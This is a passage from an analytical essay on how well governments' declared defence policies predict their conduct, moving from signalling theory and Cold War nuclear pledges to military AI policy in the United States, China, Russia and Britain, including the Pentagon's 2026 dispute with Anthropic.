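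Experienced writers make smaller errors of the same kind. Klare dates the First Committee's vote on the nuclear resolution to 6 November 2025, but the vote had already taken place when France explained its position on 31 October. Schwab and colleagues' rule against secondary sources guards against such errors. Coders of defence texts can also store the original sentence, its date and its web address next to each code, so that a second person can check the code against the sentence.

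The students call their findings preliminary, and a final version may correct the sentence. Datasets that have already copied the sentence would keep the error until someone checked them against the readout.

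## Whether declared policy predicts what states do

Even an accurate record of a pledge does not show whether the government will keep it. Strategists have argued about the gap between what governments say and what they do since the early nuclear age. In a 1956 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Paul Nitze, a former director of policy planning at the US State Department, separated two meanings of the word "policy". Declaratory policy is what a government says in public for its political and psychological effect, while action policy is what officials expect to guide them when they have to act. Nitze was writing about the Eisenhower administration's threat to answer aggression with massive nuclear retaliation, which he thought went well beyond what the United States would do in most crises.

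Declaratory and action policy can differ without anyone lying. A minister may sincerely promise restraint before the staff have rewritten any orders, and a war plan may outlast the government that approved it. Armed forces never carry out most of their war plans, so even a secret plan shows only what officers prepared for, and a leader might have ordered something else.

### When cheap talk informs

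Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making or going back on. It can still be worth believing if the speaker and listener want the same thing. When two ships meet in a narrow channel and one captain radios that she will pass on the right, the other should believe her, because she gains nothing from a collision. A used-car dealer's assurance that a car never breaks down is worth much less, since the dealer would say it about any car. In many cases, the speaker's and listener's interests match only partly. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that the speaker can still convey rough information in such cases, and that the message can be more precise when their interests are closer.

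Defence ministries address both allies and rivals. Two allies who will use the same targeting software both want to know how often it fails, so each can usually trust the test results the other reports. A rival has less reason to trust the same results, because the ministry wants its weapons to seem reliable whether or not they are. Promises of human control are hard to trust for a similar reason, since nearly every government gains from looking careful, including one that intends to let its weapons choose their own targets.

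### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways leaders can make their statements costly. They can tie their hands by making a commitment before an audience, usually voters or a legislature, that will punish them for not following through. They can also sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example by mobilising troops.

Either signal can separate sincere governments from insincere ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gains 10 points if other states believe that its weapons need an officer's approval to fire. An insincere government plans to drop the approval step later. If breaking the promise loses it 3 points at home, it still gains 7 overall, so it promises as readily as a sincere government. If the penalty is 15 points, it loses 5 overall and does better not to promise. The sincere government faces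 no penalty in either case because it keeps its promise.

Sunk costs work differently, because the sincere government also has to pay. Suppose each government could signal good faith by spending 12 points on a test centre. The sincere one would use the centre, which is worth 6 points to it, so it ends with 10 − 12 + 6 = 4. The insincere one has no use for the centre, so it ends with 10 − 12 = −2.

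In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war because a leader who has made a public threat finds it harder to back down. Fearon acknowledges that the logic that rules out bluffing in the models does not seem to hold in every real case.

Public threats probably bind governments more than public promises of restraint do. Voters may punish a president who threatens an enemy and then does nothing. They are less likely to punish one who promises that an officer will approve every attack and then drops the rule in a war the country is losing, and they might even demand the change. A government that wants rivals to believe in its restraint may therefore have to give up something useful in wartime, even if it is sincere.

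### How far a pledge should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much a pledge is worth. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a state is sincere about human control. Sincere states make a public pledge 90 per cent of the time, and insincere ones 60 per cent of the time. When the state makes the pledge, the analyst's belief becomes:

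(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 60 per cent

If the pledge were demanding enough that only 10 per cent of insincere states made it, 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05) = 90 per cent of the states making it would be sincere. Sincere states behave the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often insincere states make the pledge.

| Starting belief and what the state does | If 60% of insincere states pledge | If 10% of insincere states pledge |
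|---|---|---|
| 50%, makes the pledge | 60% | 90% |
| 50%, stays silent | 20% | 10% |
| 10%, makes the pledge | 14% | 50% |

A state's silence can be more informative than a pledge that is easy to make. In the first column, a pledge raises belief that the state is sincere by 10 points, while the lack of one lowers it by 30, because sincere states rarely stay silent. This assumes sincere states are free to speak, so a ministry that keeps all its rules secret would look insincere, however strict they are.

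The last row describes a rival that the analyst already distrusts. In this case, a pledge that is easy to make barely matters. Repeating it helps little, because a government that found the pledge convenient one year will usually find it convenient the next.

Nobody knows how often declared policy predicts what states do. Estimating this requires cases where historians can compare a pledge with the secret plans behind it, and such cases are rare.

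### The Soviet no-first-use pledge

The best-documented comparison is between the Soviet Union's nuclear pledge and the files of its East German ally. In June 1982 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told the United Nations in a message that the Kremlin "assumes an obligation not to be the first to use nuclear ...", as quoted in Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions*. Western commentators were already suspicious. Time's *The Dilemma of Nuclear Doctrine* had described Soviet public doctrine as an aid to propaganda, and an earlier Soviet proposal for both sides to renounce first use as loaded. NATO relied on the threat of using nuclear weapons first because it doubted that it could stop a conventional attack, so it would have given up far more than Moscow under a mutual promise.

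Little held the Soviet Union to its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. It had no opposition party or free press to punish a leader for breaking the pledge, and Brezhnev gave up no weapons. Soviet leaders could still have meant it for selfish reasons, since a CIA analysis later published by the National Security Archive judged that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, expected to win a conventional war. The CIA also judged that Soviet leaders would approve first use in two circumstances: to prevent a general defeat, which Pact theorists thought unlikely, and to pre-empt a large NATO strike, which they took seriously. Firing first at an enemy who seems about to fire would break the pledge, though the officer who ordered it might call it self-defence.

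When Germany reunified in October 1990, the West German defence ministry took over the East German army's records. East German officers had systematically destroyed papers that revealed war plans, but about 25,000 documents survived. The ministry published its findings in 1992, and the *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1992) printed Mark Kramer's English translation. *By Blood, Not Ballots* (Boll, 1994) added interviews and later evidence.

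| Year | Kind of evidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Exercise | One group of armies has about 840 tactical nuclear weapons to use: 205 Scud missiles, 380 shorter-range missiles and 255 bombs |
| 1982 | Declaration | The Soviet Union pledges not to use nuclear weapons first |
| 1983 | Exercise | "Soyuz-83" rehearses an advance to the French border in 13 to 15 days and the Spanish border in 30 to 35 |
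| 1984 | Exercise | For the first time, one part of a Pact exercise, out of five, practises defence |
| 1987 | Declaration | The Pact calls its doctrine defensive and promises never to use nuclear weapons first |
| 1988 | Exercise | Nuclear strikes return to the East German papers, in attack and now also in defence |
| 1989 | Orders and exercise | Revised orders put a defensive phase before the counter-attack, while an exercise simulates 76 nuclear strikes on Schleswig-Holstein |
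| 1990 | Exercise | In June, Soviet and East German forces simulate a nuclear attack on NATO troops |

### What the East German files prove

The files leave little doubt that the Pact planned to fight on NATO's territory. In *Warsaw Pact Military Doctrines in the 70s and 80s*, Heuser (1993) found that they set out an offensive strategy of reaching the Channel within days, which changed only gradually under Mikhail Gorbachev and against East German opposition. Russia's defence minister, Pavel Grachev, confirmed in 1992 that the Pact had massed elite troops along the border to break through NATO's defences. By 1980 the East German government had printed 4.9 billion marks of occupation money for West Berlin. Boll treats such preparations as proof of more than ordinary contingency planning. Their level of detail supports this view, since planners had already recorded who would hold which post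 in part of the West Berlin administration.

Whether the Pact planned to start the war is much less clear. Its exercises usually began with a NATO attack, as the CIA (1978) had noticed years before the pledge. The German ministry dismissed this opening as a pretext because the troops then skipped the defence and practised only mobilisation and counter-attack. This is a good argument, but an army that expected to be attacked might also plan to move the fighting onto enemy territory at once, especially if its commanders remembered the German invasion of 1941.

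The evidence that Soviet commanders ignored Brezhnev's nuclear pledge is weaker than many accounts suggest. Gural's university essay, *Declaratory Policy and Nuclear Competition*, says that Soviet military leaders secretly kept their old doctrine after the pledge. The Washington Examiner's *Combing the Cold War Archives* likewise dates the end of pre-emptive nuclear planning to 1986. Yet the German ministry found no operational nuclear plans in the exercise papers after 1981 until those from 1988, a gap that begins almost exactly when Brezhnev made his promise. Soviet commanders may have taken nuclear strikes out of joint exercises to match it. They may also have kept rehearsing them out of sight, since IDA, a US defence research institute, reports that by 1982 nuclear signalling through exercises had shifted to less visible forms. Or officers may have destroyed the plans, as standing orders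 required them to destroy documents after exercises in the Soyuz series, and a full set survives only for Soyuz-83. In discussing that exercise, the Pact's commander, Marshal Viktor Kulikov, still said that a future war would require commanders to reckon with every weapon of mass destruction.

The files also contain nothing on the decision to launch, which belonged to the Soviet general secretary. Former East German officials said that the allies learned nothing of real Soviet plans outside exercises, so the ministry was studying what Soviet generals chose to show their junior partners. According to the Wilson Center, no actual Pact war plan emerged from a former Eastern bloc archive until 2000. That plan, from Czechoslovakia, dates from 1964, long before the pledge.

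Other evidence suggests that Soviet leaders feared nuclear war more than their exercises implied. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes a study based on interviews with Soviet defence officials in the last days of the Soviet Union. In one interview, a general recalled an exercise in which Brezhnev had to press a launch button. He said Brezhnev trembled and asked the defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise. A leader with that fear could sincerely promise not to use nuclear weapons first and still approve preparations that would make first use possible.

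Secret documents are also written for an audience, which limits what an archive can prove about officials' beliefs. East German intelligence officers knew that NATO's plans were defensive, but the general staff wanted a more dangerous enemy for its exercises. On its orders, planners added 17 French divisions to the 12 West German ones. On paper, NATO then had six times the East's forces on the way to Berlin. Reports to the East German leadership on earlier NATO exercises had shown NATO outnumbered three to two. The defence minister may have given the false picture even to the National Defence Council. A historian who took those briefings as evidence of what the officers believed would be wrong, at least about those who had invented the figures.

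Heuser (2016), in *Military Exercises and the Dangers of Misunderstandings*, argues that top-secret speeches at Warsaw Pact meetings deserve more trust than propaganda. In September 1982 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, compared the international situation to the eve of the Second World War, and in January 1983 Kulikov warned that NATO could attack under cover of an exercise. The fear was probably real in part, but it also suited the generals, because the ministers who heard Kulikov concluded that they needed new missiles. Heuser also shows that secret information can do little to reassure an enemy. Western officials assumed that Eastern spies were reading NATO's plans and would report that they were defensive. An agent in NATO's headquarters was passing on top-secret papers, but some Soviet commanders still suspected a surprise attack.

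American public and secret policy differed in a similar way. In April 1982 President Reagan said on the radio that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. The next month he signed a secret directive to develop "a capability to sustain protracted nuclear conflict", according to *Protracted Nuclear War* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Reagan's supporters could answer that this capability was meant to deter a war, but Soviet officials could have said the same of their exercises.

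### The slow effect of the 1987 declaration

The Pact's declaration of 1987 had more visible consequences than Brezhnev's pledge. In the same month General Fritz Streletz sent the East German leader, Erich Honecker, a report on the implications of a doctrine of never attacking first (Streletz (1987), in *Letter, Fritz Streletz to Comrade Erich Honecker*). In November the defence minister, Heinz Kessler, told Honecker that his Soviet counterpart had explained the doctrine's military consequences (Kessler (1987), in *Letter, Heinz Kessler to Comrade Erich Honecker*). Officers were slow to accept the doctrine. Stoecker (1988), in *Eastern Europe's northern tier and proposed changes in Warsaw Pact military doctrine*, suggested that Polish, Czechoslovak and East German officers might dislike a doctrine that weakened the defence of their countries. NATO's commander remarked that summer that the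 only change he could see was a slight pause before the offensive.

Boll considers several reasons why the offensive exercises continued. He thinks the defensive doctrine was unlikely to be simply a trick and more likely described a posture the Warsaw Pact hoped to reach one day. Soviet analysts saw Western conventional weapons improving quickly, which gave cautious commanders a reason to keep the nuclear option. The generals may have been under less political control than outsiders assumed. Or they may have wanted NATO to see the exercises and be frightened, which would make the exercises a form of declaratory policy. Offensive plans also let reformers and hardliners keep working together despite disagreeing about everything else.

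An outsider in 1987 who took the declaration at face value would have correctly predicted the direction of change, but not what happened in the next two years. The declaration may not have caused the change. Warsaw Pact staffs had begun practising defence in 1984 and 1985, before anyone announced it, and Gorbachev's wider policy led to both the declaration and the later orders.

### China's pledge and the closed archives

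China has said since its first nuclear test, in 1964, that it will never use nuclear weapons first. Those who believe the pledge point out that no Chinese leader has withdrawn it, and that for decades China kept a small arsenal with its warheads stored apart from the missiles, a poor arrangement for a surprise attack. Sceptics reply that China is now building a larger force that it can launch faster. They also doubt that Beijing would keep the pledge if, in a war over Taiwan, American conventional strikes were destroying its nuclear missiles.

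China's nuclear build-up is only weak evidence about whether its no-first-use pledge is sincere. A state that means to strike only in retaliation needs missiles that can survive an attack or launch before it lands, and so does a state that wants the option of going first. Sincere and insincere governments would therefore both build much of this force. The record of non-use is no better as evidence, since no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, whether or not it had made a pledge. Only internal Chinese documents could show whether officers train for first use, and historians cannot read them.

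*When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Talmadge, Narang and Michelini, 2024) examined Soviet, Chinese and Indian pledges not to use nuclear weapons first. It concluded that adversaries believe such a pledge only if relations are already fairly good or the state has no ability to strike first. Both situations are rare, and the researchers infer that an American pledge would also change few minds without changes in relations or weapons. The study measures only whether rivals believe a pledge, and they may disbelieve one that the state would keep. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns against calling every nuclear statement a threat, because people stop preparing once the threats come to nothing. It also warns that habitually calling them bluffs could leave a country exposed to a real threat.

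### The dispute over strategy documents

Most defence strategy documents are less specific than a nuclear pledge. They cover dozens of subjects in general terms, and some analysts think they are hardly worth reading. Logan and Friedman (2022), in *The Case for Getting Rid of the National Security Strategy*, argue that a strategy has to rank goals because money is limited, and that American documents avoid doing so because the losers would fight back. Bargaining between departments therefore produces a text that endorses nearly everything. President Biden's 2022 strategy suggested a smaller role in the Middle East but did not mention moving any troops. A defence budget requires such choices, and in 2022 it showed that the shift away from the region was so far only talk. Friedman repeated the argument for CSIS in 2023 and added that the documents had also failed to coordinate the bureaucracy.

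Budgets can reveal a ministry's priorities on AI testing, for example when it promises rigorous testing but funds no test staff. They are much less informative about human control, because an approval step costs almost nothing and the same budget line could buy a drone that waits for an officer's approval or one that doesn't. The written rule may be the only public evidence of a state's position on human control.

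Defenders of the documents argue that they influence the bureaucracy. The introduction to McGrath's *A Review of the 2022 National Defense Strategy* calls texts signed by a president or cabinet secretary "the source code" of what the government will do and spend. *Understanding National Security Strategies Through Time* makes the milder claim that presidents use their strategies to push reluctant officials. An official who wants to stop a project can quote a signed text in a meeting more easily than a minister's unwritten wishes. Departments would hardly fight over every phrase of a draft if nobody would ever use the phrases against them, so the bargaining that Logan and Friedman deplore is evidence that the words have some force.

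Public statements also create expectations abroad. Allies plan around them, and opponents can quote them back. A government that promises human control and then fields a weapon without it has to explain itself, which a government that made no promise can avoid. Once enough governments have made the promise, those that refuse also have to give reasons. This is the main argument that declarations shape norms, but it is difficult to test because the same shared interest may produce both the promise and the norm.

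The evidence from American presidents is thin but slightly favours the view that declared policy predicts what states do. The Washington Examiner's *Is Trump's national security strategy really that important?* argues that George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Joe Biden generally kept to the themes they had published, though these were broad enough to make that easy. Gannon found more systematic evidence that warmer wording about another state is associated with fewer crises, but this evidence concerns relations between states.

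Logan and Friedman mostly ask whether a strategy document guides policy, while a foreign analyst needs to know only whether it predicts policy. They note that when a strategy does contain a real choice, the administration has usually already made it and wants to justify it. Their example is the 2012 defence strategy, which said that the army would no longer be large enough for long counter-insurgencies and that forces in Europe would shrink. Budget caps had forced the decision, so the document may have been redundant as guidance, but foreign readers could still use it to predict what the Pentagon would do next.

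### Which pledges about software could be costly

A rival can count missiles because they are large and slow to build, but it may be unable to check a rule that an officer must approve each attack, since the rule may exist only as a software setting. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) applies signalling theory to this problem. Following scholarly literature that includes *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, it adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's. Installment costs are paid over time, like the upkeep of a system for tracking AI chips in data centres. Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the state can recover them later depending on how it acts. CSET's example is investment in interpretable AI models, which may recover some of the expense if the models prove easier to use.

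CSET lists policy statements and votes in multilateral bodies as ways of tying hands, but these work only if somebody is likely to notice a breach. In the earlier example, a government gained 10 points from being believed and risked a penalty of 15. If outsiders have a 1 in 10 chance of finding out that it dropped the approval step, the expected penalty is 1.5 points, so the government still gains by lying. The chance of discovery has to exceed two in three before lying leaves it worse off. For software, access to evidence therefore often matters more than the size of the penalty.

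The pledges below are invented. The suggestions on testing, chips and interpretable models draw on CSET's lists.

| Pledge | How to make it costly | What outsiders could check | How a state could still evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An officer approves every attack." | Pass a law with penalties for breaches | Attack records, if legislators or judges can read them | Approve targets without looking at them |
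| "We test every system before use." | Build test sites and hire staff | Sites, budgets and published results | Ignore bad results |
| "Our drones cannot choose targets." | Leave out the processors they would need | The hardware, on inspection or after capture | Fit the processors later |
| "We train military AI only at declared sites." | Keep accounts of AI chips every year | Chip records and site visits | Adapt a civilian model |
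| "Our officers can see why the AI recommends a target." | Pay more for interpretable models | Demonstrations to allies | Use a different model in war |

A democracy can bind itself most clearly by passing a law. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to require by statute a minimum of human involvement in lethal force. It argues that a rule about fully autonomous weapons would miss the urgent problem, which is the spread of modern AI through many kinds of operation. Foreign rivals would not learn from a statute what happens inside a command post, but American judges and legislators would have a reason to ask.

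Using drones without onboard processors comes closest to a signal that an insincere state would refuse to send. Such a drone needs a radio link to a person, so an enemy can stop it from attacking by jamming the link. An army that planned to let its drones choose targets would not accept that weakness, and an inspector could confirm that the processors were missing. A sincere state's drones would be just as vulnerable, so few armies would agree to remove the processors while their rivals kept them. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) considers tying hands and sinking costs as ways to deter an enemy, but removing the processors would undercut deterrence, because the state could no longer threaten an enemy with drones that keep fighting under jamming.

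Pledges about training are easier to verify, because an inspector can count chips and visit a data centre, but they are less informative about weapons. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, points out that general-purpose models make it easy to turn civilian AI to military use, so even an accurate account of every chip would not show what the finished model is for.

Checks on software also go out of date with the next update. Inspecting the update process would help, for instance to confirm that two officials sign each new version and that nobody can alter the record, but the owner would have to let outsiders into systems it guards closely. CSET accepts that openness meant as a signal conflicts with security. The conflict is sharpest for nuclear decisions. A government could show an ally how it tests a drone, but it is unlikely to show a rival the software that would carry a missile warning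 to its own president.

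## Military AI statements checked against conduct

Outsiders can rarely inspect the software inside a weapon, but they can look for evidence of how seriously a government takes its promises in its contracts, its hiring and firing of testers, its conduct in war and its votes. Comparing this conduct with a published text, they may find that the government broke its own rule, that the rule is loose enough to permit almost anything, or that nobody outside the armed forces can tell whether it was followed. Clear breaches are rare in the public record on military AI, largely because many of the rules are loose and much of the conduct is secret.

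### What a researcher can compare

| Conduct | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Which systems a ministry pays for | The same drone may wait for approval or attack without it |
| Operations | How forces use AI in a war | Most accounts come from armed forces, manufacturers or campaigners |
| Staffing | Whether anybody is there to do the promised work | A head count does not measure the quality of the work |
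| Contracts | Which limits a ministry accepts or refuses | A ministry may refuse a limit on principle, with no plan to exceed it |
| Signatures | Whether a government will put its name to a text | Signing is easy when nothing follows from it |
| Votes | Which side a government takes when it has to choose | The government may object only to one paragraph, or to the forum |

Operations can be the hardest evidence to interpret, even though they seem the most direct. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target, had hunted down retreating fighters without direct human control. The manufacturer's chief executive replied that the drone cannot attack unless an operator pushes a button. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) note in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* that outsiders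 can hardly verify which account is right. A drone's wreckage would look much the same either way, so only the operator's records or the software settings could settle the question.

Counting breaches also favours governments that make vague promises. Suppose one government publishes ten precise rules and breaks two, while another publishes ten aims too vague to break. The first has a breach rate of 20 per cent and the second a rate of zero, so the second looks more honest. A fairer study would report how many statements an outsider could test, then how many of those the government kept. The first government would score eight out of ten, and the second would have no score.

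### Bode's comparison of China, Russia and the United States

Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark leads AutoNorms, the most sustained attempt to compare what states say about autonomous weapons with what they do. In the 2023 article, she and four colleagues compared the positions of China, Russia and the United States in the Geneva talks with the weapons each was developing, funding and using. They start from the idea that repeated practice can create a norm, meaning a shared sense of what is appropriate, before diplomats write it down. For example, if many armies let an operator approve targets within seconds, such quick approval comes to seem normal.

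*How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026) describes how a team gathers its evidence. Its members observe UN meetings, talk informally with diplomats and attend closed expert meetings whose rules forbid them to name the speakers. They also read manufacturers' brochures, press releases and interviews. They check claims about military systems against civilian products, which often use the same technology and are more fully documented. They cannot observe exercises in Russia or China. Accidents can bring out more information. After air defence systems fired on their own side, more people spoke up and more reports appeared on how the systems worked.

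All three governments were sceptical of binding rules while their armed forces pursued more autonomy. The finding on air defence is more useful for judging promises of human control. According to Bode, operators of these systems often have little time to veto an attack, sometimes as little as ten seconds. Drawing on research into how people work with machines, the 2023 article names three conditions for meaningful control: the operator understands how the system picks targets, knows the situation outside, and can question what the system recommends. The team found that operators' decision-making capacity fell short of these conditions. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the resulting norm gives people a reduced role and treats it as "appropriate" and "normal". Counting breaches would miss this, because a ministry breaks no rule if it keeps a human in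 the loop, even one who does very little.

Bode and colleagues interpret statements and practices without a published coding scheme, so readers cannot work out from the article what share of its promises each state kept. They chose three of the largest developers, and smaller armies may behave differently. Much of the evidence on hardware comes from companies that have reasons to exaggerate autonomy in sales brochures and to play it down after a controversial strike. The article also argues for new international law, but a reader could accept its whole account of air defence and still oppose a treaty, on the grounds that a ten-second veto is the most human control possible against a salvo of missiles.

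### AI in American operations in 2026

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to an appeals court order reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites reports that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. The US military confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the war with Iran and said that people make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

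None of this breaks Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service explains that the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" do not require manual control, or even a human in the loop. Someone has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate on its own. Software that only suggests targets falls outside the directive. As of April 2026, nobody had publicly shown that the Pentagon was running Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon.

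US practice also helps define what US policy means. Bode and colleagues point out that US delegates in Geneva cited Phalanx and Aegis, naval systems that can fire on incoming missiles automatically, as models of appropriate human-machine interaction. Existing weapons are unlikely to fail a standard based on them.

Outsiders cannot observe how much the officers who approved strikes on Iran could question the software. The military's public assurance that people made the final decisions also needs checking. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) refers to reports that link military AI to serious harm to civilians in American operations in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza. Even if the reports are right, they would not show that a machine decided, since an officer can approve a bad recommendation. Records of how long each approval took and how often officers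 rejected a target would be much better evidence.

Congress gets some evidence of whether military conduct matches policy. By law the defence secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 and explain the reasons. The secretary must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems. If Congress published even the number of approvals, outsiders could begin to compare the directive with how it is applied.

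### The contract dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. When the Pentagon later demanded that Anthropic allow "any lawful use", the company was willing to adapt its usage policy but kept its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but that today's best AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

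On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might expose the government to spying or sabotage. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the department cancelled Anthropic's contracts and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor. According to Anthropic's court filing, the department also required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

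Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different legal powers. In August a federal judge in California called the designation unlawful retaliation, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block uses the department considered authorised.

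Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

The Pentagon broke none of its published rules on autonomy when it refused Anthropic's terms, since Directive 3000.09 does not forbid fully autonomous weapons. The refusal is still more informative than most strategy documents, because the department chose to give up Claude, which by Anthropic's account was its most widely used advanced model.

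The department's motive is less certain. It may want to build weapons of the kind Anthropic ruled out. It may equally object to any supplier deciding how the armed forces fight, even if it has no such weapons in mind. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department gave the second explanation when he said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The Pentagon's response to the same limit proposed by someone with public authority would help distinguish these motives. If the Pentagon also fought a ban written by Congress, it would be objecting to the limit itself.

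Litigation helps researchers because a government in court has to give reasons and submit documents. Governments rarely have to defend their strategy documents in this way. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record the government submitted to justify its actions as "slim".

### A smaller testing office and a new command

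In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 people to 46 and to stop using contractors. He called some of its functions redundant, and the armed services do have their own testers. The director keeps the duties assigned by Directive 3000.09, but the directive sets no staffing level, so the cut did not violate it. Outsiders cannot tell whether 46 people review test plans as thoroughly as 94 did.

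Hegseth is meanwhile creating an organisation to field drones faster. On 30 September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, and a team called Project Agincourt is setting it up. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained the team's one-page schedule:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send out implementation guidance and direct the services on career fields for robotics |
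| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on powers over acquisition and other matters |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a nominee for commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Begin initial operations |

A new command of this rank needs authorisation from Congress, but the plan may go ahead in some form without it. The team wrote that if no legislation comes, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

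The command's name proves little about human control. Its stated mission is to build and sustain "unmanned capabilities" at scale, and an unmanned drone may have a remote pilot. The staffing is better evidence of priorities. In its documents, the Pentagon asks for both speed and testing, but it is adding people and a four-star headquarters for speed while it has halved the central office that oversees realistic tests. This is consistent with the preference for speed in Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum and with the slogan "Maximum lethality, not tepid legality", which Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, quotes from Hegseth's remarks when the Pentagon took its new name. An analyst could probably have predicted these changes from Hegseth's own statements, but not from the 2023 directive alone.

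### Chinese restraint and Chinese weapons

Whether China's conduct matches its statements depends on which statement is checked. Its delegates in Geneva have insisted that autonomous weapons remain under meaningful human control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*. But the ban China proposed would not cover any weapon that people can still stop.

Bode and colleagues list Chinese loitering munitions, including the CH-901, that can reportedly fly autonomously and identify and locate targets. If the crew can call off the attack, the CH-901 falls outside the ban China proposed, and building it is consistent with that proposal. Whether it meets the promise of meaningful human control depends on whether a person approves each attack after the weapon locates a target, which the public descriptions do not make clear.

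Outsiders cannot be sure how capable these weapons are. Brookings (2020) found it difficult to evaluate Chinese systems "described or advertised as" autonomous. Companies selling drones at an air show want them to look advanced, while the army that buys them has reasons to hide what they can do. Bode's team still could not watch Chinese exercises in 2026. The researchers also knew of no public Chinese law against developing fully autonomous weapons and had little information on whether the army had internal prohibitions.

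Chinese weapons programmes are weak evidence that China's support for limits is insincere. Sceptics conclude that China supports limits only where it gives up nothing, and its delegation showed no clear urgency about a treaty at the Geneva meetings Bode and colleagues attended. But Bode and colleagues also trace China's position to a fear that more advanced states would use such weapons to "start a war or pursue hegemony", which points mainly to the United States. A government with that fear could sincerely want a ban that bound both sides and keep arming until it got one. China's reaction to a draft treaty that covered weapons its army already has would be better evidence.

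### Russian claims about law and technology

Russia has promised very little about human control. It told the Geneva group that it was committed to human control but that each state should choose the "specific forms and methods", a commitment that almost any practice would satisfy.

Russia offers compliance with existing humanitarian law in place of new rules, but Bode and colleagues find that it breached that law. Russia told the group that "strict compliance" with the law was a priority. On 14 July 2022 it fired Kalibr cruise missiles at the Ukrainian city of Vinnytsia and said it had used high-precision weapons against a meeting of Ukrainian officers. The missiles struck a residential area and killed more than 20 civilians. The strike bears on how far Russia's assurance can be trusted, as does the wider finding by the OSCE, a European security organisation, that Russian forces repeatedly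 violated the law. The strike is not evidence about AI, since no one has suggested that the missiles chose the target.

Russian statements about technology, by contrast, have claimed more than the armed forces did. In September 2022 the head of a new AI department in the defence ministry said that almost all Russian high-precision weapons contained AI. Observers of the first months of the invasion had described Russia's use of such systems as minimal. A researcher who treated the ministry's claim as evidence of conduct would have greatly overestimated how much Russian commanders had handed over to machines. Russian forces have gained experience since, so the 2022 comparison is a poor guide to what they use now.

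The evidence on Ukraine and Israel is not yet enough to judge whether military conduct matches official statements. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, cites activists who say that drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflicts but have not spread widely. Claims like this do not identify a specific strike and a published rule that it broke, and a comparison needs both.

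### British safeguards that outsiders cannot check

Britain has published more detailed rules than China or Russia, which should make its conduct easier to judge. In *Britain's military AI revolution* (October 2026), Iain Overton of the charity Action on Armed Violence argued that Britain was adopting military AI quickly while secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raised concerns about human control.

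Overton's criticisms do not all describe a gap between text and practice, and a ministry could deserve every one of them while fully complying with JSP 936. Secrecy is compatible with JSP 936, whose checks are internal. Reliance on contractors is also compatible, provided that a separate team verifies what they deliver. The charge of weak safeguards is partly a criticism of the rules themselves, which allow exceptions.

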